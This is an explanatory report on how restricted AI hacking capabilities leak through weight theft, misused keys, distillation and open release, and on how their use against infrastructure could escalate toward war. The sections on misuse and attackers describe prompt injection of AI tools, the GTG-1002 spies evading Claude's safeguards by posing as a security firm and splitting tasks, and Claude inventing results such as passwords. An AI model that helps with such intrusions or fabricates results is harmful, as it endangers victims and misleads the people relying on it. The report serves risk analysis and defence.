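# Economic disruption and the risk of full-scale war from AI falling into the wrong hands

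## The danger and its parts

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can now find flaws in software faster than people can repair them. Because this ability helps attackers as well as defenders, developers and governments try to control who can use the most capable models. The danger is that these controls fail and outsiders use such a model to attack electricity, payments or other services that a country needs every day. The damage could spread through the economy, and a government that blamed another state for the attack might respond with force.

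In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a project that brought together 12 technology companies to find and fix software flaws before attackers could use them. It was built around Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. One of them had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system that runs many firewalls, according to POWER's *Project Glasswing*, a briefing for electricity companies. Suppose that an outsider gains access to a similar model, breaks into a power company and cuts off a city's electricity for several days. Nobody claims the attack. The government has recovered some code, and an intelligence assessment points towards a rival state but is inconclusive. The public wants an answer, and ministers have to decide whom to blame and how to respond.

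The outsider in this story is an example of the "wrong hands", meaning any person, group or state that uses an AI capability that its developer or the responsible government meant to keep from them.

### From an escaped model to a war

Six steps lead from the model to a war.

1. The capability escapes. Someone steals the model, uses it without permission, copies its abilities or turns a deployed AI tool against its owner.
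2. The new holder attacks a computer network with it.
3. An essential service stops, that is, one whose loss quickly endangers life or economic activity (electricity, water, health care, food supply, transport, payments).
4. Firms and households that depend on the service lose money, and the losses spread.
5. A government decides who was responsible and responds.
6. The response and the reply to it grow into a war.

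The model itself may escape, in the form of its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a 2025 roundtable whose participants regarded the theft of weights as a geopolitical risk, because a group that could never train such a model might still adapt a stolen one. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Anyone can download the resulting *open-weight model*, and the developer can never take it back. Capabilities can also spread by other routes, some of which transfer only part of a capability.

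To stop a power station or a cold store, an attacker usually has to get past the office computers and into the *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and refrigerators. The government's response begins with *attribution*, which means establishing who carried out the attack and with how much confidence. Skilled attackers sometimes imitate another group's known methods so that investigators accuse the wrong party. *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, calls this a false flag operation. *Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed the government's response by running one scenario four times with different participants. They played the senior US officials who advise the president,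 and first had to deal with a massive cyberattack.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a similar path from a model with offensive abilities, through an attack, to damaged infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and more international conflict. But Chin puts cyberattacks and war in different classes. Harm from a cyberattack is "first-order" and "linear", meaning that it follows directly from the attack along a traceable path. War is a second-order effect. It grows out of an international environment that is already unstable (in Chin's example, because states are racing to develop AI), where almost any event could set it off. This distinction seems right. An engineer or an economist can trace how a break-in causes a blackout and the resulting losses, but a government's response is a choice that depends heavily on how relations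 between the two states stood before the attack.

The chance of war also depends on the length of the sequence. Once a capability has escaped, the chance of war by this route is the product of five conditional chances: that an attack follows the escape, that the attack stops a service, and so on. If each were one in five (an invented figure to show the arithmetic), one escape in 3,125 would end in war. Estimating the steps separately and multiplying can understate the danger, though, because a bitter rivalry makes an attack more likely and also makes the victim more willing to retaliate. A state with its own capable models and hackers can also start at the attack, without any escape.

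### Where real incidents have stopped

Most real incidents end well before the later steps. In early November 2026 hackers took over refrigeration systems at supermarkets in at least six European countries and warmed the food until it spoiled, at a total cost in the millions, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). The attackers exploited controllers with direct internet connections, outdated software and weak or default passwords. Experts found no evidence that they used AI, so the case is good evidence of how exposed such equipment is but provides none about what AI adds. The incident did reach the question of who was to blame, which remained unanswered. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos, quoted in Outlook India's *From France To Sweden*, thought the two most plausible culprits were a state demonstrating its capability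 and a lone hacker with personal reasons. Whether the case is a matter for diplomats or the police depends on which it was.

An attack on the Polish power grid in December 2025 came closer to a serious loss of service. The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026) reports that the intruders disrupted operations at about 30 sites, reached operational technology and disabled some equipment beyond repair, but nobody lost power. The security company Dragos attributed the attack with medium confidence to a Russian state-sponsored group. ESET, another security company, attributed it with medium confidence to Sandworm, a Russian group that overlaps with the one Dragos named.

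In July 2026 suspected Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. The effect on the national supply was too small to notice, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026), and the minister responsible described the victim as a "small-scale energy generator". The incident also fits poorly with the sequence from disruption to war, because the fighting came before the cyberattack. The United States and Israel had been striking Iran since February, as TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline* notes.

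John Halstead, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds the general record of cyberattacks reassuring. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, he observes that the base rate of damage from them does not seem very large. The incidents above support him, but they come from a period when few groups could seriously threaten a power grid. Past damage would be a poor guide if many more groups acquired that ability.

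### Who might hold the capability

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sorts attackers by motive and, to a degree, by skill. An attacker's fear of retaliation also matters for the later steps. The table's entries on retaliation are judgements rather than measurements.

| Holder | Aim | Resources | Fear of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money | Very uneven; organised groups have planning and support staff | Moderate; low where the local police leave them alone |
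| Lone individuals | Satisfaction, a grievance or a cause | Mostly tools that anyone can get | Low if they expect to stay anonymous |
| Terrorist groups | Violence for an ideology | Mostly the same public tools | Low |
| Hostile states | Advantage over a rival | Dedicated staff, money and long preparation | High, since they have territory, forces and an economy to lose |
| Insiders | Discontent, or the aim of whoever recruited them | Access from within, which can replace skill | Fairly high, since an employer knows who they are |

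The rows overlap. A disgruntled employee may be working for a criminal gang, and some states work with organised criminals. The aims also limit the harm. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, and has little to gain from a collapsed economy. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable said that criminals were making plenty of money without AI and had no reason to replace methods that worked.

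GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines what it would take to do $100 billion of damage by attacking the American grid, and finds no single technical obstacle that an AI model could remove. The hard part is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The leading states may already be able to do this, but the most capable attackers have also tended to have the most to lose, and outside an active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to hold these states back considerably.

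AI could weaken the link between capacity and restraint, because it adds to an attacker's resources without changing the attacker's aims or fears. A terrorist group that gained a state's capacity would be no more restrained than before. GovAI replies that a system good enough to enable low-skilled attackers to carry out a $100 billion grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. That is a reason not to build policy around this one scenario, but it offers little reassurance about the system itself.

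Some of the same dangers can arise without a human attacker, when an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) attacks a network without anyone's authorization and the victim looks for people to blame.

### Two scales of harm

Investors have mostly treated hacking as a problem for individual firms. After the refrigerator attacks, a Reuters columnist argued in The Jakarta Post that hacking may be becoming a problem for whole economies. These harms differ in scale, and it helps to define each scale before using words like "crisis".

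Recorded losses from cyberattacks range from thousands of euros to billions of dollars, and larger figures come only from scenarios. A butcher's shop in Belgium lost about €15,000 of meat in the refrigerator attacks, according to Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe*. NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, did far more damage. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a threat model from 2024, puts the costliest cyberattack up to then at more than $10 billion. GovAI estimates that $100 billion of damage would take a blackout of about a week affecting around 100 million people. In 2015 Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers cutting off power to 93 million people in 15 American states and Washington, D.C., with losses of up to $1 trillion, as Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* reports.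 Nearly the same number of people lose power in both scenarios, so the tenfold gap must come from other assumptions, presumably how long the power stays off and which knock-on losses are counted.

| Level of economic disruption | What happens | Case or scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's loss | A business loses stock, sales or data | The Belgian butcher |
| Losses across many firms | A sector or a group of countries suffers, but national output hardly moves | The refrigerator attacks; NotPetya |
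| National shock | Output, prices or payments suffer across a country | GovAI's grid scenario |
| Global shock | Trade and finance carry the damage to countries that nobody attacked | No cyberattack so far |

The scenarios are far worse than anything on record. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a couple of hours, according to TechRadar's *Researchers say Russian government hackers were behind attempted Poland power outage*. That is roughly half a million person-hours without electricity. GovAI's scenario comes to about 17 billion, more than 30,000 times as much. (This is consistent with GovAI's own estimate of four orders of magnitude beyond any grid cyberattack on record.) Yet $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of annual American economic output, so an attack could be far worse than any yet seen and still not cause a recession by itself.

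Economic disruption here means disruption caused by an attack. Job losses from automation, which can happen even when everyone uses AI as its developers intended, are a separate subject with different causes and remedies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats them separately from cyberattacks.

The scale of conflict has four levels. *Espionage* is the theft of information. *Sabotage* damages or interrupts something. *Limited strikes* use armed force briefly against selected targets, and *full-scale war* is sustained fighting between the armed forces of states. Cyberattacks are nearly always espionage or sabotage. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) places offensive cyber operations, including attacks on power plants and hospitals, below the threshold of large-scale armed conflict. Attackers may deliberately stay below that threshold. In one scenario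 in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a leading cyber power prepares to cut off about a million American customers, aiming to do billions of dollars of damage without provoking unequivocal retaliation.

The Correlates of War project, one of the standard academic datasets, classifies a conflict as an interstate war once sustained combat between states has killed at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. Civilian deaths, such as those of patients in a hospital that has lost power, do not count towards that number.

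Severe economic disruption does not imply a high risk of full-scale war, or vice versa. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack, and the United States imposed sanctions, but neither country went to war over it.

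## How AI capabilities reach people they were not meant for

An AI capability can reach unintended users in several ways, and what they get depends on the route. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model permanently, while someone with a stolen password can use it only until the owner notices. Both hold a *compromised AI capability*, meaning a model, account or deployed AI tool that someone has stolen, used without permission, copied or turned against its owner. A capability can also spread without wrongdoing, when a developer publishes a model's weights or another developer independently builds the same capability. The table compares these routes, and its entries on speed are rough judgements.

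| Route | What the holder gets | What else the holder needs | Can the owner notice and stop it? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The complete model, free of monitoring | Computing power and some engineering skill | May notice; cannot recall the copy | Long preparation, then hours or days to copy |
| Misused access | The model's answers while the access lasts | Very little | Yes, by cancelling the account or key | Immediate |
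| Distillation | Part of the ability, in a model of the holder's own | A model to train, computing power, specialists | Can block accounts; cannot recall answers | Weeks or months |
| Open release | The complete model | Computing power | No | Immediate |
| Independent reproduction | A similar ability | Everything needed to train a model | No | Months or years, less as costs fall |

### Theft of the weights

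*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how thieves might steal a model and what it would take to stop them, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Theft is attractive because training a model costs far more than running one. RAND collected estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million on training GPT-4 and Google spent nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. These prices are out of date, but a thief still avoids the large cost of training and pays only the small cost of running the model.

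The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations into which the weights fit. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might work it out from the weights. The thief then has to run the model on suitable machines, which would be routine for a state or an AI company, but a lone individual would have to rent a lot of computing power without attracting attention.

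RAND listed 38 ways to get at an AI model's weights, in nine groups. Some are common hacking methods, such as exploiting a flaw in outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. An attacker can also look for a forgotten copy with weaker protection, break in through a supplier, bribe or blackmail an employee, or plant one. The methods range from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer to a military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Protection against one method often does nothing against another. For example, perfect password rules don't protect a company from an engineer who has been bribed.

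RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defined a matching *security level* for each (SL1 to SL5). A system at a given level should stop the attackers in its own row of the table below and in the rows above it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Ordinary commercial security, such as regular updates and a second check at login |
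| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | No weights on personal devices; a log of all sensitive access; outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
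| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight layers |

The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for stronger attackers. A company can therefore be well protected against criminals and still be vulnerable to a state. These estimates are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable at the time.

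A limit on how fast data can leave is one defence that may work even after an intruder has got in. The weights of a large model fill terabytes. Copying out one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second, which gives the defenders a chance to notice. Some experts thought such a limit would hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought it both ineffective and very disruptive.

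Among the developers, Anthropic has been fairly specific about whom it can stop. It used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), on which more capable models need stricter safeguards. The ASL-3 standard includes protection against theft of the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed this standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's protections a year later were meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect against these attackers.

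Other developers have said less. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated review of company statements, reports that Google DeepMind claimed SL2 security and that xAI claimed it could stop a motivated attacker without state backing. OpenAI did not say which attackers it could stop. The review found DeepMind's claim credible and xAI's very implausible. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability. It then required its strictest security safeguards for work on them and kept many workloads paused until it could move them to the new standard.

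Outsiders give similar estimates. A specialist's undated talk, *Security*, put most leading laboratories at the end of SL2, moving toward SL3. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put them at roughly SL3. Nobody outside the companies can check these estimates properly. For example, Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, but the public version withholds the caveats on six of them and does not identify which six.

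If these estimates are right, a criminal gang would probably fail to steal the weights, while a leading state might well succeed. This is a little reassuring, because a state has more to lose from a reckless attack than a gang does. But a state could use a stolen model in secret for years, and a gang that did succeed might publish the weights, making them available to anyone.

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and, less clearly, a Mistral model in 2024. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intruders usually go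 undiscovered for years, so a company might not know that its model had been copied.

### Misuse of someone else's access

An intruder with a working account does not have a copy of the model but hardly needs one, because the developer supplies the computing power and the intruder only has to enter prompts.

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Bloomberg reported this on 21 April, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group had shown screenshots and given a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic and had valid credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's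 past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

The intruders used Mythos regularly, but reportedly for harmless tasks such as building simple test websites. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. They still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign of activity beyond the contractor's environment.

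In August Anthropic described what may be the same incident. An outsider had tipped off the company in April, and it had confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an *API key*, a string of characters that a customer's software sends to show that it may use the model. The access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights or any customer data. The month, the model and the contractor setting match Bloomberg's story, but the two accounts differ on how the intruders got in, and Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly that they describe one event.

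The case is worrying more for how easily people got in than for what they did. They broke no encryption, and nothing limited them to building websites. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was inevitable. Anthropic had approved about 40 companies, where thousands of people probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but a contractor's login is not evidence that a state has done so. A state could also recruit a contractor, though, and would have good reason to keep it secret.

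Contractors may also work with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's data-labelling contractors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests from public customers. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they exchanged about 133 million messages and answers with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so nobody noticed for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

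Criminals also steal AI keys from paying customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They stole one victim's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In a separate case, a politically motivated hacker used stolen keys to attack several victims. All of these attackers used less capable versions of Claude. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos lines, in the period up to August 2026, but it could only report misuse that it had detected.

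It can take weeks to notice that the wrong person has a key, although cancelling it takes only minutes, as the April incident showed. An intruder's requests arrive through a real customer's account, and each may look harmless by itself. Anthropic says it caught several attacks of this kind only by comparing many requests over time. It therefore plans to keep 30 days of data on the use of its most capable models, which will affect customers who had arranged for it to keep none.

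An attacker can also take over an AI tool that a company already runs. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material the tool will read, such as a web page, so that the tool carries them out as if its owner had given them. The attacker then has whatever access the owner gave the tool, which may include files, email or other software. Anthropic's August report gives an economic reason to think this is difficult on a large scale. Anyone who could reliably hijack other people's AI tools could get free computing power for ordinary work, and no significant operation of this kind is known to exist. The argument is sensible for mass hijacking but less convincing for a single attack on one power company's AI tool, because that attacker only has to succeed once and is not looking for free computing power.

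### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on another's answers so that it gains part of the other's ability. Developers often do this with their own models to sell smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do the same to a developer's model by sending it many questions and collecting the answers. RAND counted this among its 38 methods, although the rival does not obtain the weights.

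Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude on an industrial scale. It counts over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. It says the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total and concentrated on Claude's strengths in coding, reasoning through long tasks and using software tools.

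Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The accused firms used resellers, who spread the traffic over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Anthropic could see the copying only when it looked at many accounts together and found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts.

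Anthropic says it traced each campaign to its source with high confidence, partly through data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published enough for outsiders to check this. TechInformed noted at the time that none of the three firms had replied publicly. Anthropic also competes with these firms and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its traffic figures are probably the strongest part of the accusation. Its claim that the Chinese firms' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much harder to judge, because it published no measurement of how much the copying had improved the Chinese models.

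The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated its accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek, among other Chinese laboratories, in September. The only misuse of a Fable or Mythos model in Anthropic's report was a case of distillation.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* provides some better evidence about whether hacking ability can pass from one model to another in this way. Anthropic trained other models on transcripts of its own system's work, with and without defences against copying. One defence replaces the model's detailed reasoning with a summary, and another rewrites the short remarks a model makes between steps of a task. The defences clearly reduced the other models' gains on coding and hacking tests, while the results in biology were mixed. Since there were gains to reduce, the transcripts do seem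 to carry some offensive skill. Anthropic considers a copying attempt successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on tests of this sort. (A transcript may contain many exchanges, so this threshold is not directly comparable with the campaigns' totals.) When the report appeared, the defences covered only one model, Fable 5, and the company called them "not yet highly robust".

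Distillation is a worse way than theft for an outsider to get a dangerous capability, because it requires a capable model to start from, a lot of computing power and people who know how to train models. A criminal gang is unlikely to have all of these, but an AI company or a state may, and can then give the copied model to others. Anthropic expects the copy will usually lack the original's safeguards, since the people who make it have no particular reason to rebuild them.

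The owner can block the accounts, but the people running them keep the answers they have already collected. The campaigns can also adapt quickly. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### Open release and independent reproduction

People can get an open-weight model without stealing it, and they can train it further to weaken its refusals. RAND pointed out that once a model is published, the security of the remaining copies no longer matters. A firm that has used distillation to copy part of a restricted model can also publish the result. A terrorist group could then benefit from a distillation campaign that it had neither the money nor the skill to run.

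How long this takes depends on the *capability lag*, the time between the first model with a given ability and the first openly available model that matches it. A single figure for the lag can mislead. An open model may have caught up on a test that averages many subjects but still be well behind at breaking into networks, or the reverse. The measured lag also depends on how much computing power each model may use on a task and which software tools the testers provide. The starting date matters too, because a developer may have had the ability for months before announcing it.

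*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* offers the opinion that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, is equal to Mythos 5, the restricted successor of Mythos Preview, but gives no test results to support it. If the opinion is correct, the lag between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model was about four months at most. Confirming this would require testing GLM 5.3 and Mythos 5 on the same hacking tasks, with the same tools and budget.

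Other developers can also reproduce an ability without copying anyone's model, but they need the research ideas behind it, which are even harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass on some of these ideas. A person can also take them to a new employer without taking any files. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Such a theft would help only indirectly, because the thief would still have to build and train a model.

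Falling costs make this easier every year. The most advanced models may become more expensive to train, because their developers are trying to do something new. But the cost of matching an existing ability tends to fall, because chips improve, researchers find more efficient methods, and later developers can avoid the first one's mistakes. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. If the cost of matching it halved every year (an invented rate), it would be under $5 million after four years. A project that only a handful of companies could afford at first would then be within reach of many companies and most governments, even if no model's weights ever left its developer's control.

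For a group with little money, the cost of running a model can matter more than the cost of training one, since the group may download a model that somebody else paid to train. Developers use distillation and other methods to fit much of a large model's ability into a smaller one, which needs fewer machines and so costs less to run. Falling costs also make it affordable to let a model try the same break-in hundreds of times.

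Keeping a model from outsiders therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use it. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Most browsers update themselves, so such fixes can reach users well before an open model can find the same flaws. But a few extra months would have done little to protect the neglected refrigeration controllers that hackers took over in November.

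## What attackers can do with advanced AI

Breaking into a computer network usually takes five stages. The attacker looks for targets, finds a flaw in one of them, enters through it, and moves from the first machine to more valuable ones. Finally, the attacker carries out the purpose of the break-in, such as copying files, demanding a ransom or switching something off. The stages overlap, and an intruder who gets stuck often goes back a step. AI can help at every stage, but more at some than at others.

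| Stage | What it used to require | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Time to search for an organisation's machines, including forgotten ones | One person can search hundreds of organisations at once |
| Finding a flaw | Knowledge of many kinds of software, and patience | Far more attempts for the same money, with less expertise |
| Entering | A method that suits the particular machine | Quick adjustment when a method fails |
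| Moving through the network | Learning the layout of an unfamiliar system | Work that took days can take hours or minutes |
| Acting | A purpose, and knowledge of what is valuable or fragile | Faster sorting of stolen data; the purpose still comes from a person |

If hacking requires less skill, more people can attack. If each attempt costs less and agents can work on many targets at once, each attacker can reach more victims. Faster attacks leave defenders less time to react.

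Attackers seldom use a model by itself. They put it inside a *harness*, software that lets the model run commands, keeps a shared record of what it has found and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes one such harness, ARTEX. Its developer published it in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. He withdrew it in October because criminals and spies were using it, but copies still circulate. The FBI examined ARTEX systems controlled by attackers and found that most ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). These models were cheap and capable, and they complied without visible resistance when a user described the work as security testing. Most of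 these attackers therefore did not need to steal Mythos or any other restricted model.

The security company Kaspersky investigated intruders who attacked schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. They broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an AI-directed tool, it secured lasting access and examined the first machine within two minutes, then mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it took less than an hour to reach other machines, collect passwords and export a database. Going from installing the tool to controlling the administrators' accounts took three to four days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The tool worked in short bursts, so most of the delay presumably came from the people directing it.

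### A test against professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and seven AI agents look for flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, a harness that writes new instructions for each task, starts helper agents when needed and sorts its own findings.

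ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its submissions were correct, which implies two false reports. Existing agents such as Codex and CyAgent did worse. This suggests that the harness, the software around a model, matters a great deal, and that attackers can become more capable by improving it as well as by using a better model.

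Jasper's *ARTEMIS*, a co-author's summary, reports that some versions of the ARTEMIS agent cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. Attackers gain more from scale than from this modest saving, because professionals are scarce, while anyone who can pay for the computing power can start a hundred copies of an agent in one afternoon.

The experiment covered one network and ten people, and it used models that are now more than a year old. It also measured only the number of flaws found, and finding flaws is only one part of an attack. Many other tests of AI hacking leave out even more, because they use simulated networks that nobody is guarding. In a real company, somebody may notice strange traffic, disconnect a machine or change a password during the attack. Current agents are conspicuous, and the FBI found that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms.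 An agent that completes a simulated attack might therefore fail against an alert security team. But many real networks have no such team, and the FBI also warned that ARTEX may finish before defenders can organise a response.

OpenAI judged that its much newer Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, the highest on its scale. It delayed its own work as a result, which is a reason to take the judgement seriously. But this is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it does not show how often such a model would succeed against a defended network.

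### From thirty targets to more than a thousand

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies built software to control Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target about 30 technology companies, chemical manufacturers, financial institutions and government agencies. To get past Claude's safeguards, they claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

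Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025). Anthropic inferred this share of the labour from the pace and volume of requests. People still decided when to move from scouting targets to attacking them, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Claude also sometimes invented results, including passwords, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). At the time no independent agency had confirmed that China was responsible, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "unfounded speculation", as reported in Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025).

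By the autumn of 2026, AI agents let one person attack far more targets with less supervision. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform that sets AI agents to work on a problem. He found about two dozen copies in malicious use and watched several hackers at work. The busiest was a Chinese speaker who gave the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions and sent them to attack online shops and company websites. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*.

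Fagerland estimated that the hacker had used about $5,000 of AI processing, or roughly $50 for each successful break-in and about $4 for each site tried. A successful break-in typically took 23 hours. A hundred of them, one after another, would have taken more than three months, but the campaign lasted less than a month, so the agents must have worked on several sites at once. At these prices it makes sense to attack a target with only a one-in-twelve chance of success, which would be a poor use of a skilled person's day.

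TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out that the $5,000 price is an estimate, since nobody has seen a bill. The estimate also leaves out the hacker's own time and the work of turning access into money. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken, if any. Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information. The site breached at SharkNinja, a maker of home appliances, held only product support information, so breaking into it fell far short of gaining control of the company.

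Some attackers don't pay for the AI they use. *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found an operation that used stolen AI keys to run agents that searched for more keys.

States have also adopted these tools. The security company CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. They included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. A person working at a keyboard typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, but with ARTEX the group could exceed 1,500, as Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said in an interview that The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) relays. (Many of those commands probably achieved nothing, so the ratio overstates the gain in useful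 work.)

CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations in its written report, but told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised. The larger figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence, but it may be closer to the true number of victims.

The intrusion into a Greek government body also depended on old stolen data. The operator gave the agents a set of keys from 2022 that apparently still worked, and another key from a 2024 email leak. The agents then found their way to the internal network. AI can make old stolen data more valuable because few human hackers would have the patience to read through it all for the one key that still works.

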